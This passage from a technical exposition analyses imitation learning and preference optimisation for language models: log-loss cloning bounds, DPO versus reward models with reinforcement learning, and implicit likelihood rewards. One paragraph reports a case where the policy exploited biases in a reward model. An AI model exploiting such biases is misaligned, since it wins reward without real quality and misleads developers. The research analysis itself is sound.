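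The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ is another f-divergence, and here it compares whole responses. The length $T$ does not appear in the bound.

If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the learned policy's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4% of the range. The older analysis has an additional factor of $T$, the length of the response.

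That factor disappears because the probability that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a response is the same whichever of them writes it. At each token, we compare what the writer wrote with what the other would have written. The probability is the same in both cases because the two share a history until they first disagree. The error rate measured on the demonstrator's text therefore equals the error rate on the learner's text, provided that we count responses containing a disagreement and not individual disagreements.

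The guarantee is weaker when demonstrators vary in what they write, as people do. The shortfall is then at most $R$ times the Hellinger distance, a bound that equals 5.8% of the range in the same example. Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent demonstrator. Foster and colleagues prove a tighter bound for cases where the demonstrator's choices have little effect on the reward, but they also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in general.

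Among other things, these results require the total reward to have a fixed range, which is reasonable when someone judges the response as a whole. If each token can earn up to 1 instead, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $T$ for a consistent demonstrator and to $T^2$ for one whose responses vary.

The learner must also reuse what it learns across positions. If the A-or-B learner above estimated a separate probability for each of 1,000 positions, its total KL would be about $T/(2n)$. That is 0.05 nats with 10,000 demonstrations and 5 nats with 100, which would make the model nearly useless. Transformers plausibly meet this condition because they apply the same weights at every position. But the policy class must still be small relative to the data, and for a network with billions of parameters, simple counts of its size don't give a useful number, so the theorem identifies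 what the error depends on but doesn't predict how large it will be.

Under these conditions, asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches helps less than one would expect from the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of this kind improves on log-loss cloning for every policy class, even in easy environments. DAgger, one such method, can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each step.

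Experiments tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the episode length varied from 50 to 500 steps, and the reward was scaled so that the demonstrator averaged 1. The gap between the imitator's reward and the demonstrator's was about the same at every length for the robot and shrank slightly with length for the game.

In the one language task, by contrast, the imitator's shortfall grew with length when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Small transformers learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and earned a reward of 1 for a valid string. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task itself, since longer strings need a more complex policy. They report that the size of the demonstrator network's weights, by a measure theorists use as a proxy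 for complexity, also grew with length. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but the proxy is indirect, and text may well be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

### When no candidate matches the data

All of this assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. A small student model cannot represent everything its teacher does, and a model given only part of the history cannot match a demonstrator that uses all of it. The $1/n$ bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for rewards built from a few features still holds then, but it measures error relative to the candidate with the smallest forward KL, which may not write the best responses.

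Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example of this. Here is a version with numbers. One prompt in a thousand is of a rare type, which the demonstrators answer with a string of Bs. They answer every other prompt with a string of As. There are only two candidate models:

- The rare-failure model is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it picks A or B at random for each token.
- The common-failure model is perfect except on a group that makes up 10% of prompts, where it starts with B one time in five.

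The rare-failure model gets 0.1% of prompts wrong and the common-failure model 2%. Their forward KL divergences from the demonstrators are $0.001\times T\ln 2$ and $0.1\times\ln 1.25$.

| Length | KL of rare-failure model | KL of common-failure model | Model that likelihood selects | Its failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.022 | Rare-failure | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.022 | Common-failure | 2% |
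| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.022 | Common-failure | 2% |

The log loss penalizes the rare-failure model on every token of a response that was already wrong after the first few. The longer the response, the more this penalty outweighs the one for a brief but frequent mistake. Maximizing likelihood would still select the common-failure model if it failed on 6% of prompts at length 100, or on 18% at length 300. More data would not help, because these figures come from the exact divergences. Maximizing a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one would select the rare-failure model at every length.

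In general, Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee of the form

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\pi_E)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

For log-loss training, the paper proves an upper bound on $C$ that grows in proportion to $T\log W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the demonstrator's probability for a token and a candidate's. The example shows that this growth can happen. If the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the demonstrators, a $C$ of 1,000 allows log-loss training to select one with a squared distance of 0.1. Without a limit on $W$, $C$ has no limit.

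Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that no training method based on a sum of per-token losses can avoid a factor proportional to $T$ in the worst case, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. It applies even with unlimited data, and even to some methods that train on the learner's own prefixes. But in the example used in the proof, the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrators is only $2^{-T}$. For 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, so a factor of 100 would be unnoticeable. They acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The example with two candidates is more worrying in practice, although it concerns only the log loss.

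The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps $C$ constant at any length. It compares candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole response, and passes the ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. This limits how much any one response can affect the comparison, even if one candidate gives it an extremely low probability. However, the method requires a search over pairs of candidates, which is impractical for neural networks.

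Changes that take less computation help less. In distillation, a developer can mix a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm, which caps the loss on each token and removes the dependence on $W$ but not on $T$. Fitting the response in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces the factor to $T/K$, at least for a simple type of model whose vocabulary has two tokens, but the computation grows very steeply with $K$. For the same type of model, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can make the factor almost independent of length, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. A factor of about $\sqrt{T}$ remains possible.

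### Mistakes that cannot be taken back

Even when the model class is adequate, how much an error matters depends on how likely the model is to recover from it. Suppose a response goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off track, gets back on track with a fixed probability at each later token. The table gives the chance that the response is off track at a given point.

| Chance of recovery per token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
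|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If a model cannot recover from token errors, they accumulate over a long response until nearly every response has failed. Even a 1% chance of recovery per token makes the failure rate level off as responses get longer.

SFT can teach a model to recover from mistakes only if the demonstrations contain mistakes and corrections, and polished examples seldom do. The usual argument for letting a learner generate its own text is that it sees its own mistakes and learns what to do after them. Swamy and colleagues point out that this argument does not obviously apply to language models, which cannot delete tokens they have written unless given a way to backtrack.

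Whether a model can recover from an error by adding tokens depends on the task. In a worked solution, the model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, without losing credit from a grader who checks only the final answer. In a reply that must be a single valid piece of code, a stray opening line may make the whole reply invalid. Ending the response early can never be undone, and neither can many actions taken through tools, such as sending a message. For errors that can't be undone, the quantity $u$ in the DAgger bound is as large as the whole reward. Labels from the demonstrator on the model's own prefixes cannot reduce $u$, because the demonstrator could not recover from the error either. Such labels help only if they prevent the error.

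Training on a model's own text can help a lot when the model can recover from its errors. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but a good second action makes up for any first action. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the pattern, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the pattern's complexity. DAgger can ignore the first step and learn the correction in a handful of episodes, however complicated the pattern is. Foster and colleagues describe the example as somewhat contrived, but it shows a reason for training on a model's own text that is unrelated to length, since the task has only two steps.

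## When a separate reward model changes the result

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling, yet many developers still fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning on its scores. Swamy and colleagues asked why these extra steps should help. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that nothing computed from a data set can hold more information about its source than the data set itself. A reward model can therefore lose information about the annotators' preferences but cannot add any, and text generated by the language model cannot add any either.

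### Why the two routes should agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same policy if there is no reference model, the policy gets an entropy bonus with β = 1, every optimization reaches its exact optimum, and the reward models can express the scores $\log\pi(y)$ of the candidate policies and no others.

Direct likelihood and reward modeling both fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons using the same set of scores, so both choose the same score, $r=\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then chooses the candidate policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $e^{r}$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which is itself a candidate, so reinforcement learning chooses the same policy as direct likelihood.

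Reward models output arbitrary numbers rather than log-probabilities. This alone doesn't change the result, because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. The assumption that a reward model and a language model are interchangeable fails if giving each response a single score can express different preferences from multiplying token probabilities.

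With a reference model, the optimal policy for the reward $\log\hat\pi$ is proportional to $\hat\pi\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which may not be a candidate. In that case, reinforcement learning gives the candidate nearest to it in reverse KL, while DPO gives the candidate whose log ratios best fit the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the candidates include the best of all policies, both with and without the reference model.

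If the reward models can instead express exactly the candidates' log ratios, that assumption is unnecessary, because the optimal policy for $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is π itself. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the two routes perform equally well when the classes match one to one, even if neither contains the truth.

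### Self-play and supervised fine-tuning

A similar result holds for demonstrations. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, in which a model learns to tell human responses from those of its own previous version. A simplified variant replaces SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one and samples from the current model. For a demonstration $y$ and a sample $y'$, its average gradient is

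$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')].$$

The second term equals $\sum_{y'}\nabla\pi_\theta(y')$, the gradient of a sum that is always one, so it is zero. The first term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

In the two-token example, 61.5% of the 130 demonstrations begin with A, while the reference model begins with A half the time. SFT and SPIN both push the logit for an opening A up by 0.115 on average. But SFT's estimate from a single demonstration has a variance of 0.237, and SPIN also uses a sample from the model, which adds 0.25, so SPIN needs about twice as much data for the same precision.

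The sample has to come from the current model, because the second term stops being zero if the opponent stays frozen while the model trains. The frozen reference model writes AA more often than the demonstrators do (0.40 against 0.308), so the linear loss would fall without limit as the model made AA rarer. SPIN's logistic loss prevents this. At the start of a round, the model and its opponent are identical and the logistic loss has a slope of one half, so the average gradient is exactly half of SFT's. The two methods diverge as the round goes on, but self-play converges only when the model matches the data, which is also SFT's optimum.

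### A gap the theorems do not predict

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes for preferences by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint with one added linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair. The table gives the share of 600 test posts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

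| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting model and number of training steps, the online route did about six points better. Extra training does not explain this, because a second offline pass added only 2.5 points at the smaller size. But unlike the offline pairs, the online pairs come from the model itself and are the extremes of 25 samples, which may contrast more sharply than two summaries that a person compared.

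Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations, including that the model's own samples are valuable in themselves. They reply that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data, and that one could in principle compute the optimal policy from the reward without sampling. This shows that the samples add no new information, but sampling may still be what makes the reward usable for learning, because nobody can run the backward recursion on a real model.

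A second explanation is that additional samples make the optimization easier even if they carry no new information, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. When the number of posts used for online training was nearly tripled, the win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. These small gains are evidence against a benefit from further increasing the number of samples, but having some additional samples may still help.

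Regularization could also contribute to the gap. DPO's loss restrains the model only on the responses in the data, whereas a reverse KL penalty depends on what the model writes. Swamy and colleagues point out that both of their routes use the same regularizer, but the two routes apply it to different samples, which is the difference this explanation relies on. Their better evidence comes from two earlier papers, which some of them co-wrote, where adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap.

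Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons cover summaries from many systems, so Swamy and colleagues tested this by replacing them with pairs from the SFT model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline model 65.2%. They reject the explanation because 65.2% is still well above 56.8%. At equal numbers of training steps, however, the online advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, as it should if the explanation is right. Swamy and colleagues instead attribute this to the online run mostly relabelling the same kind of samples with a reward model rather than GPT-4o.

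Finally, separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than the policies did. For the smaller models, the validation likelihood was 0.593 for the reward model, 0.567 for a policy trained on log-probabilities without a reference, and 0.526 for DPO, where guessing gives 0.5. The separate models were also best at picking good summaries from a large set of samples. But the models differed in more than the form of the reward, since the reward models were trained at ten times the policies' learning rate and the scale β differed between the two kinds of policy.

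### Checking can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues failed to refute the explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. In a maze, a reward only has to encode where the exit is and that walls are solid, while a policy has to encode the right direction at every junction.

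One proposed explanation is that fitting a reward model finds a fairly simple reward, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that reward. The two stages therefore search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

If the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward model in a chosen subset, then fitting a reward from that subset and running reinforcement learning gives the same result as maximizing the likelihood directly over those optimal policies. This is because each optimal policy's log-probabilities equal its reward up to a constant per prompt, so the policy and the reward predict the same choices. The benefit of a separate reward model therefore comes from restricting the rewards to the subset, and reinforcement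 learning is a way to impose that restriction on the policy. Nobody knows how to write "optimal for a simple reward" as a constraint on a language model's weights.

### Sixty comparisons, three policies

The two-token example shows how the restriction changes the result. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward of ln 4 for AB and 0 for everything else, and compare each of three pairs 20 times. AB beats AA 15 times, AB beats BA 17 times, and BA beats BB 12 times. These counts are within ordinary sampling variation of the expected 16, 16 and 10.

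DPO with an unrestricted policy matches all three frequencies exactly. A reward model with a single adjustable number, the reward for AB, pools the first two sets. AB won 32 of those 40 comparisons, or 80%, so the fitted reward is ln 4. A different one-number reward model might score only whether a response opens with A. The 17 wins over BA would then give a reward of ln(17/3), or 1.735. The table shows the resulting policies with β = 1 and the original reference model. The last column is the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

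| What the learner fits | AA | AB | BA | BB | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy (DPO) | 0.434 | 0.326 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| One reward for AB | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.262 |
| One reward for an opening A | 0.680 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.075 | −0.035 |

The unrestricted policy fits the comparisons slightly better than the reward for AB (total negative log-likelihood 33.2 against 33.9). It scores worse because it also fits the noise, such as BA's two extra wins over BB. The reward for AB recovers the best possible policy here only because the pooled counts happen to give exactly 80%. In another sample it would also miss that policy, but usually by less, since it has one number to estimate instead of three.

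The wrong restriction gives a lower score than the untrained reference model, which scores 0.139. Even with unlimited comparisons of the same three pairs, the reward for an opening A would score 0.029, while the unrestricted policy would reach the maximum of 0.262.

Shi and colleagues prove the corresponding general results for unlimited data. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, training a separate reward model and then optimizing the policy against it does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some environments. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward, DPO does at least as well.

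They also compare the two routes on limited data, in a task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward learner that looks for a solution with few features has an error of about $k\log d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constant factors. It is harder for DPO to use the fact that few features matter, because a policy's log ratios mix the reward with soft values. In the two-token example, the true reward is nonzero for one token choice out of six, but four of the six log ratios are nonzero.

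### Does the hypothesis explain the summaries?

The reward models in the Pythia experiments were as large as the policies and were not constrained to use few features, so whether they learned something simple has to be tested. Swamy and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was about as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at choosing among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This suggests that scoring summaries does not need a large model, but noise in the human choices could also explain the result by limiting both reward models.

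They also tested two tasks where checking should be no simpler than writing. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary that the model never sees. A checker would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The score was almost the same after online training (0.352) as after offline DPO (0.354).

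The hypothesis predicted both results, but so would other explanations. Two-word summaries give the model little room to diverge from the training data, so fresh samples should matter less. A reward model without access to the reference summaries will estimate ROUGE-L poorly, and no explanation predicts that training on inaccurate estimates would help.

### Rival accounts

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues that a policy's log ratios can recognize good answers even if the policy has not learned to write them. The closed form shows why. If we multiply the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and renormalize, the log-ratio reward puts every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, but the chance of writing a correct response grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For example, if the reference model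 succeeds once in a billion attempts, β = 1 and δ = ln 4, the new policy's success rate is at most four in a billion.

The paper tests this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the log-ratio reward of a Pythia model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the Pythia model could not generate a single valid route. This is a serious problem for the claim that log-ratio rewards are less accurate because they have to learn a generator. The test did not train policies on either reward, so it leaves open whether policies trained on a simple reward are better in other ways.

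The paper's explanation is that log-ratio rewards depend more on the exact wording of a response. Raising the probability of one response may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. A separate reward model scores an internal representation that the response and its paraphrase may share. In tests on six language models, separate reward models were more robust than log-ratio rewards when responses were paraphrased or translated, but log-ratio rewards did as well or better on new subjects, mathematics and code.

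Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, separate the reward model's contribution from that of fresh samples. They fitted a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then ran DPO on the same comparisons using both the annotators' choices and the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the reward model gives the winner a 60% chance, the training target is closer to 60% than to 100%. With Pythia 2.8B, the average win rate was 63.3% for ordinary DPO, 68.0% for this method and 72.7% for three rounds of online DPO. The reward model's probabilities gave about half of the online gain without generating new text. Probabilities from a log-ratio reward helped less than those from a separate reward model.

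Their explanation is that a separate reward model can express less. It adds one linear layer that reduces a response to a single number, while a policy scores every token against the whole vocabulary. When they flipped labels at random, the log-ratio model could memorize the flipped labels but the separate model could not. This limit would favour a separate model even on tasks where checking a response is no easier than writing one. But their labels came from a reward model, so a reward of the form a separate model learns was sure to exist.

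Online DPO's advantage also depends on an accurate reward model. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, online DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO's was 37.6%. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's results on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes the failure to the policy exploiting biases in the reward model, which came from elsewhere. Picking the best and worst of many samples makes such exploitation more likely, because the top-ranked sample may be one the reward model overrated.

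In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (March 2026), Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues trained models so that the feature statistics of their generated text matched those of the reference completions. The method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with an answer checker, but used no checker or reward model. Sampling from the model can therefore help without a separately trained reward. The choice of features still matters, as it does in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

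## Testing a recovered reward

A reward can be read out of a fine-tuned model without human comparisons or a separate reward model, so several groups have used such rewards to rank responses or train models further. The results are hard to interpret because the reward comes entirely from the model's own probabilities. If training on it helps, the reward may contain information about quality, or the improvement may have another cause.

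### What training on the readout can change

As earlier sections showed, entropy-regularized training on $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ at temperature 1 gives back the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. So does training on the log ratio of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ to a reference model, with a KL penalty toward that reference model and β = 1. Any gain over the SFT model therefore has to come from an objective other than the one that defines the readout.

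The usual change is to keep the log ratio as the reward but penalize departures from the SFT model instead of the original reference. With $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference, the closed form gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}=\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{-1/\beta}.$$

Training therefore moves the model further in the direction SFT already took it. In the two-token example with β = 1, the reference model writes AB with probability 0.10, the SFT model with probability 0.308 and the new model with probability 0.64. The new model is also the optimum for the original reward at β = 0.5, so training on the readout has the same effect as halving the temperature.

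Extrapolation raises the average reward from 0.427 to 0.887, so it helps if we want higher reward than the demonstrators' own writing gets. But the demonstrators in the example were trading reward against a KL penalty with β = 1, and by that standard the score falls from 0.262 to 0.029, below the untrained reference model's 0.139.

The result also depends on which model we subtract. The table uses β = 1 and the three references from the earlier readout comparison.

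| Reference in the reward | AA | AB | BA and BB, each | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.427 |
| Original model | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.100 | 0.887 |
| Halfway checkpoint | 0.235 | 0.471 | 0.147 | 0.652 |
| Uniform | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.140 | 0.498 |

With a uniform reference, training makes the model's most probable responses more probable, whether or not they receive any reward, so AA gains as much as AB. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening and finds that it helps when the model's most probable responses are also its best.

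Tomihari and Sato make this condition precise by showing that the gain in true reward depends on its covariance with the model's log-probability. The same calculation works for log ratios. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$, so that λ = 1 is the SFT model and λ = 2 is the extrapolated model with β = 1. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}\!\left(r,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

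A small extrapolation therefore helps if, among the model's own samples, better responses tend to have higher log ratios. In the example, this covariance is 0.409 at λ = 1. A developer can estimate it before any training by grading a few hundred samples.

### Going past a teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation in distillation in *Learning beyond Teacher*. As explained earlier, on-policy distillation is equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning on the teacher's implicit reward. The researchers multiplied that reward by a factor λ, which corresponds to 1 + 1/β in the formula above and is 1 in ordinary distillation.

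In one experiment, the teachers were copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each trained with reinforcement learning in a different domain. With λ above 1, a single student outperformed all the teachers on mathematics and programming benchmarks. With λ between 0 and 1, the student's behaviour fell between the starting model's and the teacher's. When the teacher was a larger model, using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference worked better than using the student's starting model.

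These results are good evidence that a log ratio can be a useful direction for training. But the teachers had already been trained on a reward with reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that a model trained only on demonstrations encodes one.

The factor also has to stay small. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses a λ of 1.25, which would raise AB in the example to 0.386. *REOPD* (2026) warns that multiplying every log ratio by the same factor can amplify extreme values, and that each training setting needs its own λ. The junk token from earlier has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference and $10^{-9}$ under the SFT model. At λ = 4, its weight before normalization is $10^{-36}\times10^{36}=1$. If both models give another token a probability of 0.5, its weight is only 0.5, so the extrapolated model would give a higher probability to a token that both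 models almost never produce.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on demonstrations. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a data set that includes many responses written by language models, and saved a checkpoint halfway through. Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, samples a response to one of the same prompts and scores each token by the log ratio of its probability under the finished SFT model to its probability under the checkpoint. It adjusts each token's probability in proportion to the sum of the scores from that token to the end of the response.

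GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of the SFT models on three sets of prompts, with ties counting as half a win. In each of the 12 tests, the new models won between 55.2% and 66.8% of the comparisons. Their scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, rose by 0.22 to 0.46. The next table averages the three win rates for each model and includes SPIN and GSIL, two earlier methods that use the same demonstrations.

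| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Soft values left in the reward | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Whole reward given at the end | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| No checkpoint baseline | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| SPIN | 53.8 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| GSIL | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.4 |

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over giving the whole reward at the end to better credit assignment. But a token cannot affect the tokens before it, so leaving earlier scores out of its sum only reduces noise and does not change the average gradient. The soft values also leave the average gradient unchanged, because they add an amount that depends only on the prefix. These two comparisons therefore show how much noise matters, especially for Mistral, but not that the individual token scores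 are correct.

Removing the checkpoint changes the objective, and it caused the largest drop in performance. Without it, all four models scored lower on MT-Bench than before the extra training. The reward without a baseline favours short answers, while the log ratio tends to rise with length. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so some of the difference could come from how the judge scores longer answers.

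Li and colleagues also tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1.00, and every model did best without discounting. At 0.95, a score twenty tokens later counts for 36% of its value, so the discounted total is no longer the log ratio of the rest of the response.

The extrapolation formula cannot predict how far these models moved. At the KL weight of 0.00001 that Li and colleagues used, the optimal policy would put nearly all its probability on the response with the highest log ratio. A low learning rate and limited training must have stopped the models long before that point.

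The paper guarantees that if training raises the recovered reward by $m$, the true reward rises by at least $m-2H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the response length and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two rewards on any token. In the example, $H$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.470, so the guarantee subtracts 1.88 from any gain. Moving from the SFT model to one that always writes AB raises both rewards by 0.960, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a fall in the true reward, because it counts harmless potential shaping as error.

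A stronger control would make the SFT model more confident with less compute. Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature on one set of prompts and found that their model still won at every setting, with a slightly smaller margin at a temperature of 1. A harder test would compare it with the SFT model at the SFT model's best temperature. Tomihari and Sato cite work in which even random rewards improved a model, so a gain after reinforcement learning does not by itself show that the reward was informative.

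### Likelihood as a general reward

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that every model trained on next-token prediction contains a reward model that needs no further training. The reward for each token is its logit minus the soft value of the next state. As before, the total over a response is the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Of two answers to the same prompt, the one the model is more likely to write therefore gets the higher total reward.

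They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often it picked the better response in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Guessing would score 50%. The comparison includes a reward model trained on preferences and a verifier that asks the same Qwen model whether an answer is correct.

| Scorer | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average over difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
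| Likelihood readout | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Verifier prompt | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The readout matches the trained reward model on average, mostly because it does better on chat. On mathematics, code and the hard pairs, it performs close to chance. Qwen's developers had also trained this chat model on preferences, so the readout's success on chat and safety may come from that training rather than from next-token prediction.

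In another test, a system prompt told the model which field to judge for. The readout ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly with the prompt for academic questions, but only 32.0% of the same pairs with the prompt for literature and art. So a prompt can steer the score, as expected, since prompts change what a model is likely to write.

*Generalist Reward Models* also trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own log-probabilities as the reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains from 1.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition to 10.7 on Minerva, a set of problems from university courses. In one example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short solution. The KL coefficient was 0.01, so the closed form would raise every response's probability to the power 101. The gain is therefore evidence for sharpening,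 which can help a model that can already solve a problem but often strays from the solution. Chen and colleagues, testing a competing method, used the same reward on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and got a similar gain, from 46.2% to 53.9% on MATH.

The paper's theory does not explain the gain. It bounds the SFT model's shortfall by a multiple of $H^2\epsilon$ and the retrained model's by a multiple of $H\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the largest error in any token's log-probability. But a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller shortfall, and the previous section on token errors showed that the quadratic bound can be very loose. The paper argues that repeating the procedure would achieve nothing, because the retrained model is already optimal for its own reward. With an entropy bonus, the original SFT model is also already optimal for its own reward, so the first round would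 achieve nothing either.

Without a bonus, the optimum is the model's single most probable response. In the example, AA and AB tie, and a model that settled on AA would earn no reward. Mistakes that are likely under the model are another risk with such a reward. *Generalist Reward Models* acknowledges that training could amplify biases from the original data and suggests occasional corrections from people or rules.

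### Correlation with quality

Ranking tests avoid the complications of further training. The rank correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found between a response's total reward and its quality, given in an earlier section, were consistent across tasks only when the training data included some of the model's own samples. Unlike ordinary SFT, the method then had examples of worse text to score below the demonstrations. On translation, the correlation also grew with the strength of the penalty. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the weak result on mathematics to the measure, which checks only the final number in a solution.

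They calculated each correlation over a full validation set, which mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with scores of 2 and 3 and qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, and a hard prompt has two with scores of 0 and 1 and qualities of 0.3 and 0.2. The rank correlation over all four is 0.6, although the worse response to each prompt has the higher score. Correlations within each prompt would show whether better responses get higher rewards.

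### Log ratios against a dedicated head

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues that log ratios depend more on exact wording than a separate reward model does. The separate model applies a linear layer, or head, to the language model's internal representation of a response. The paper trains both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs from the same starting models.

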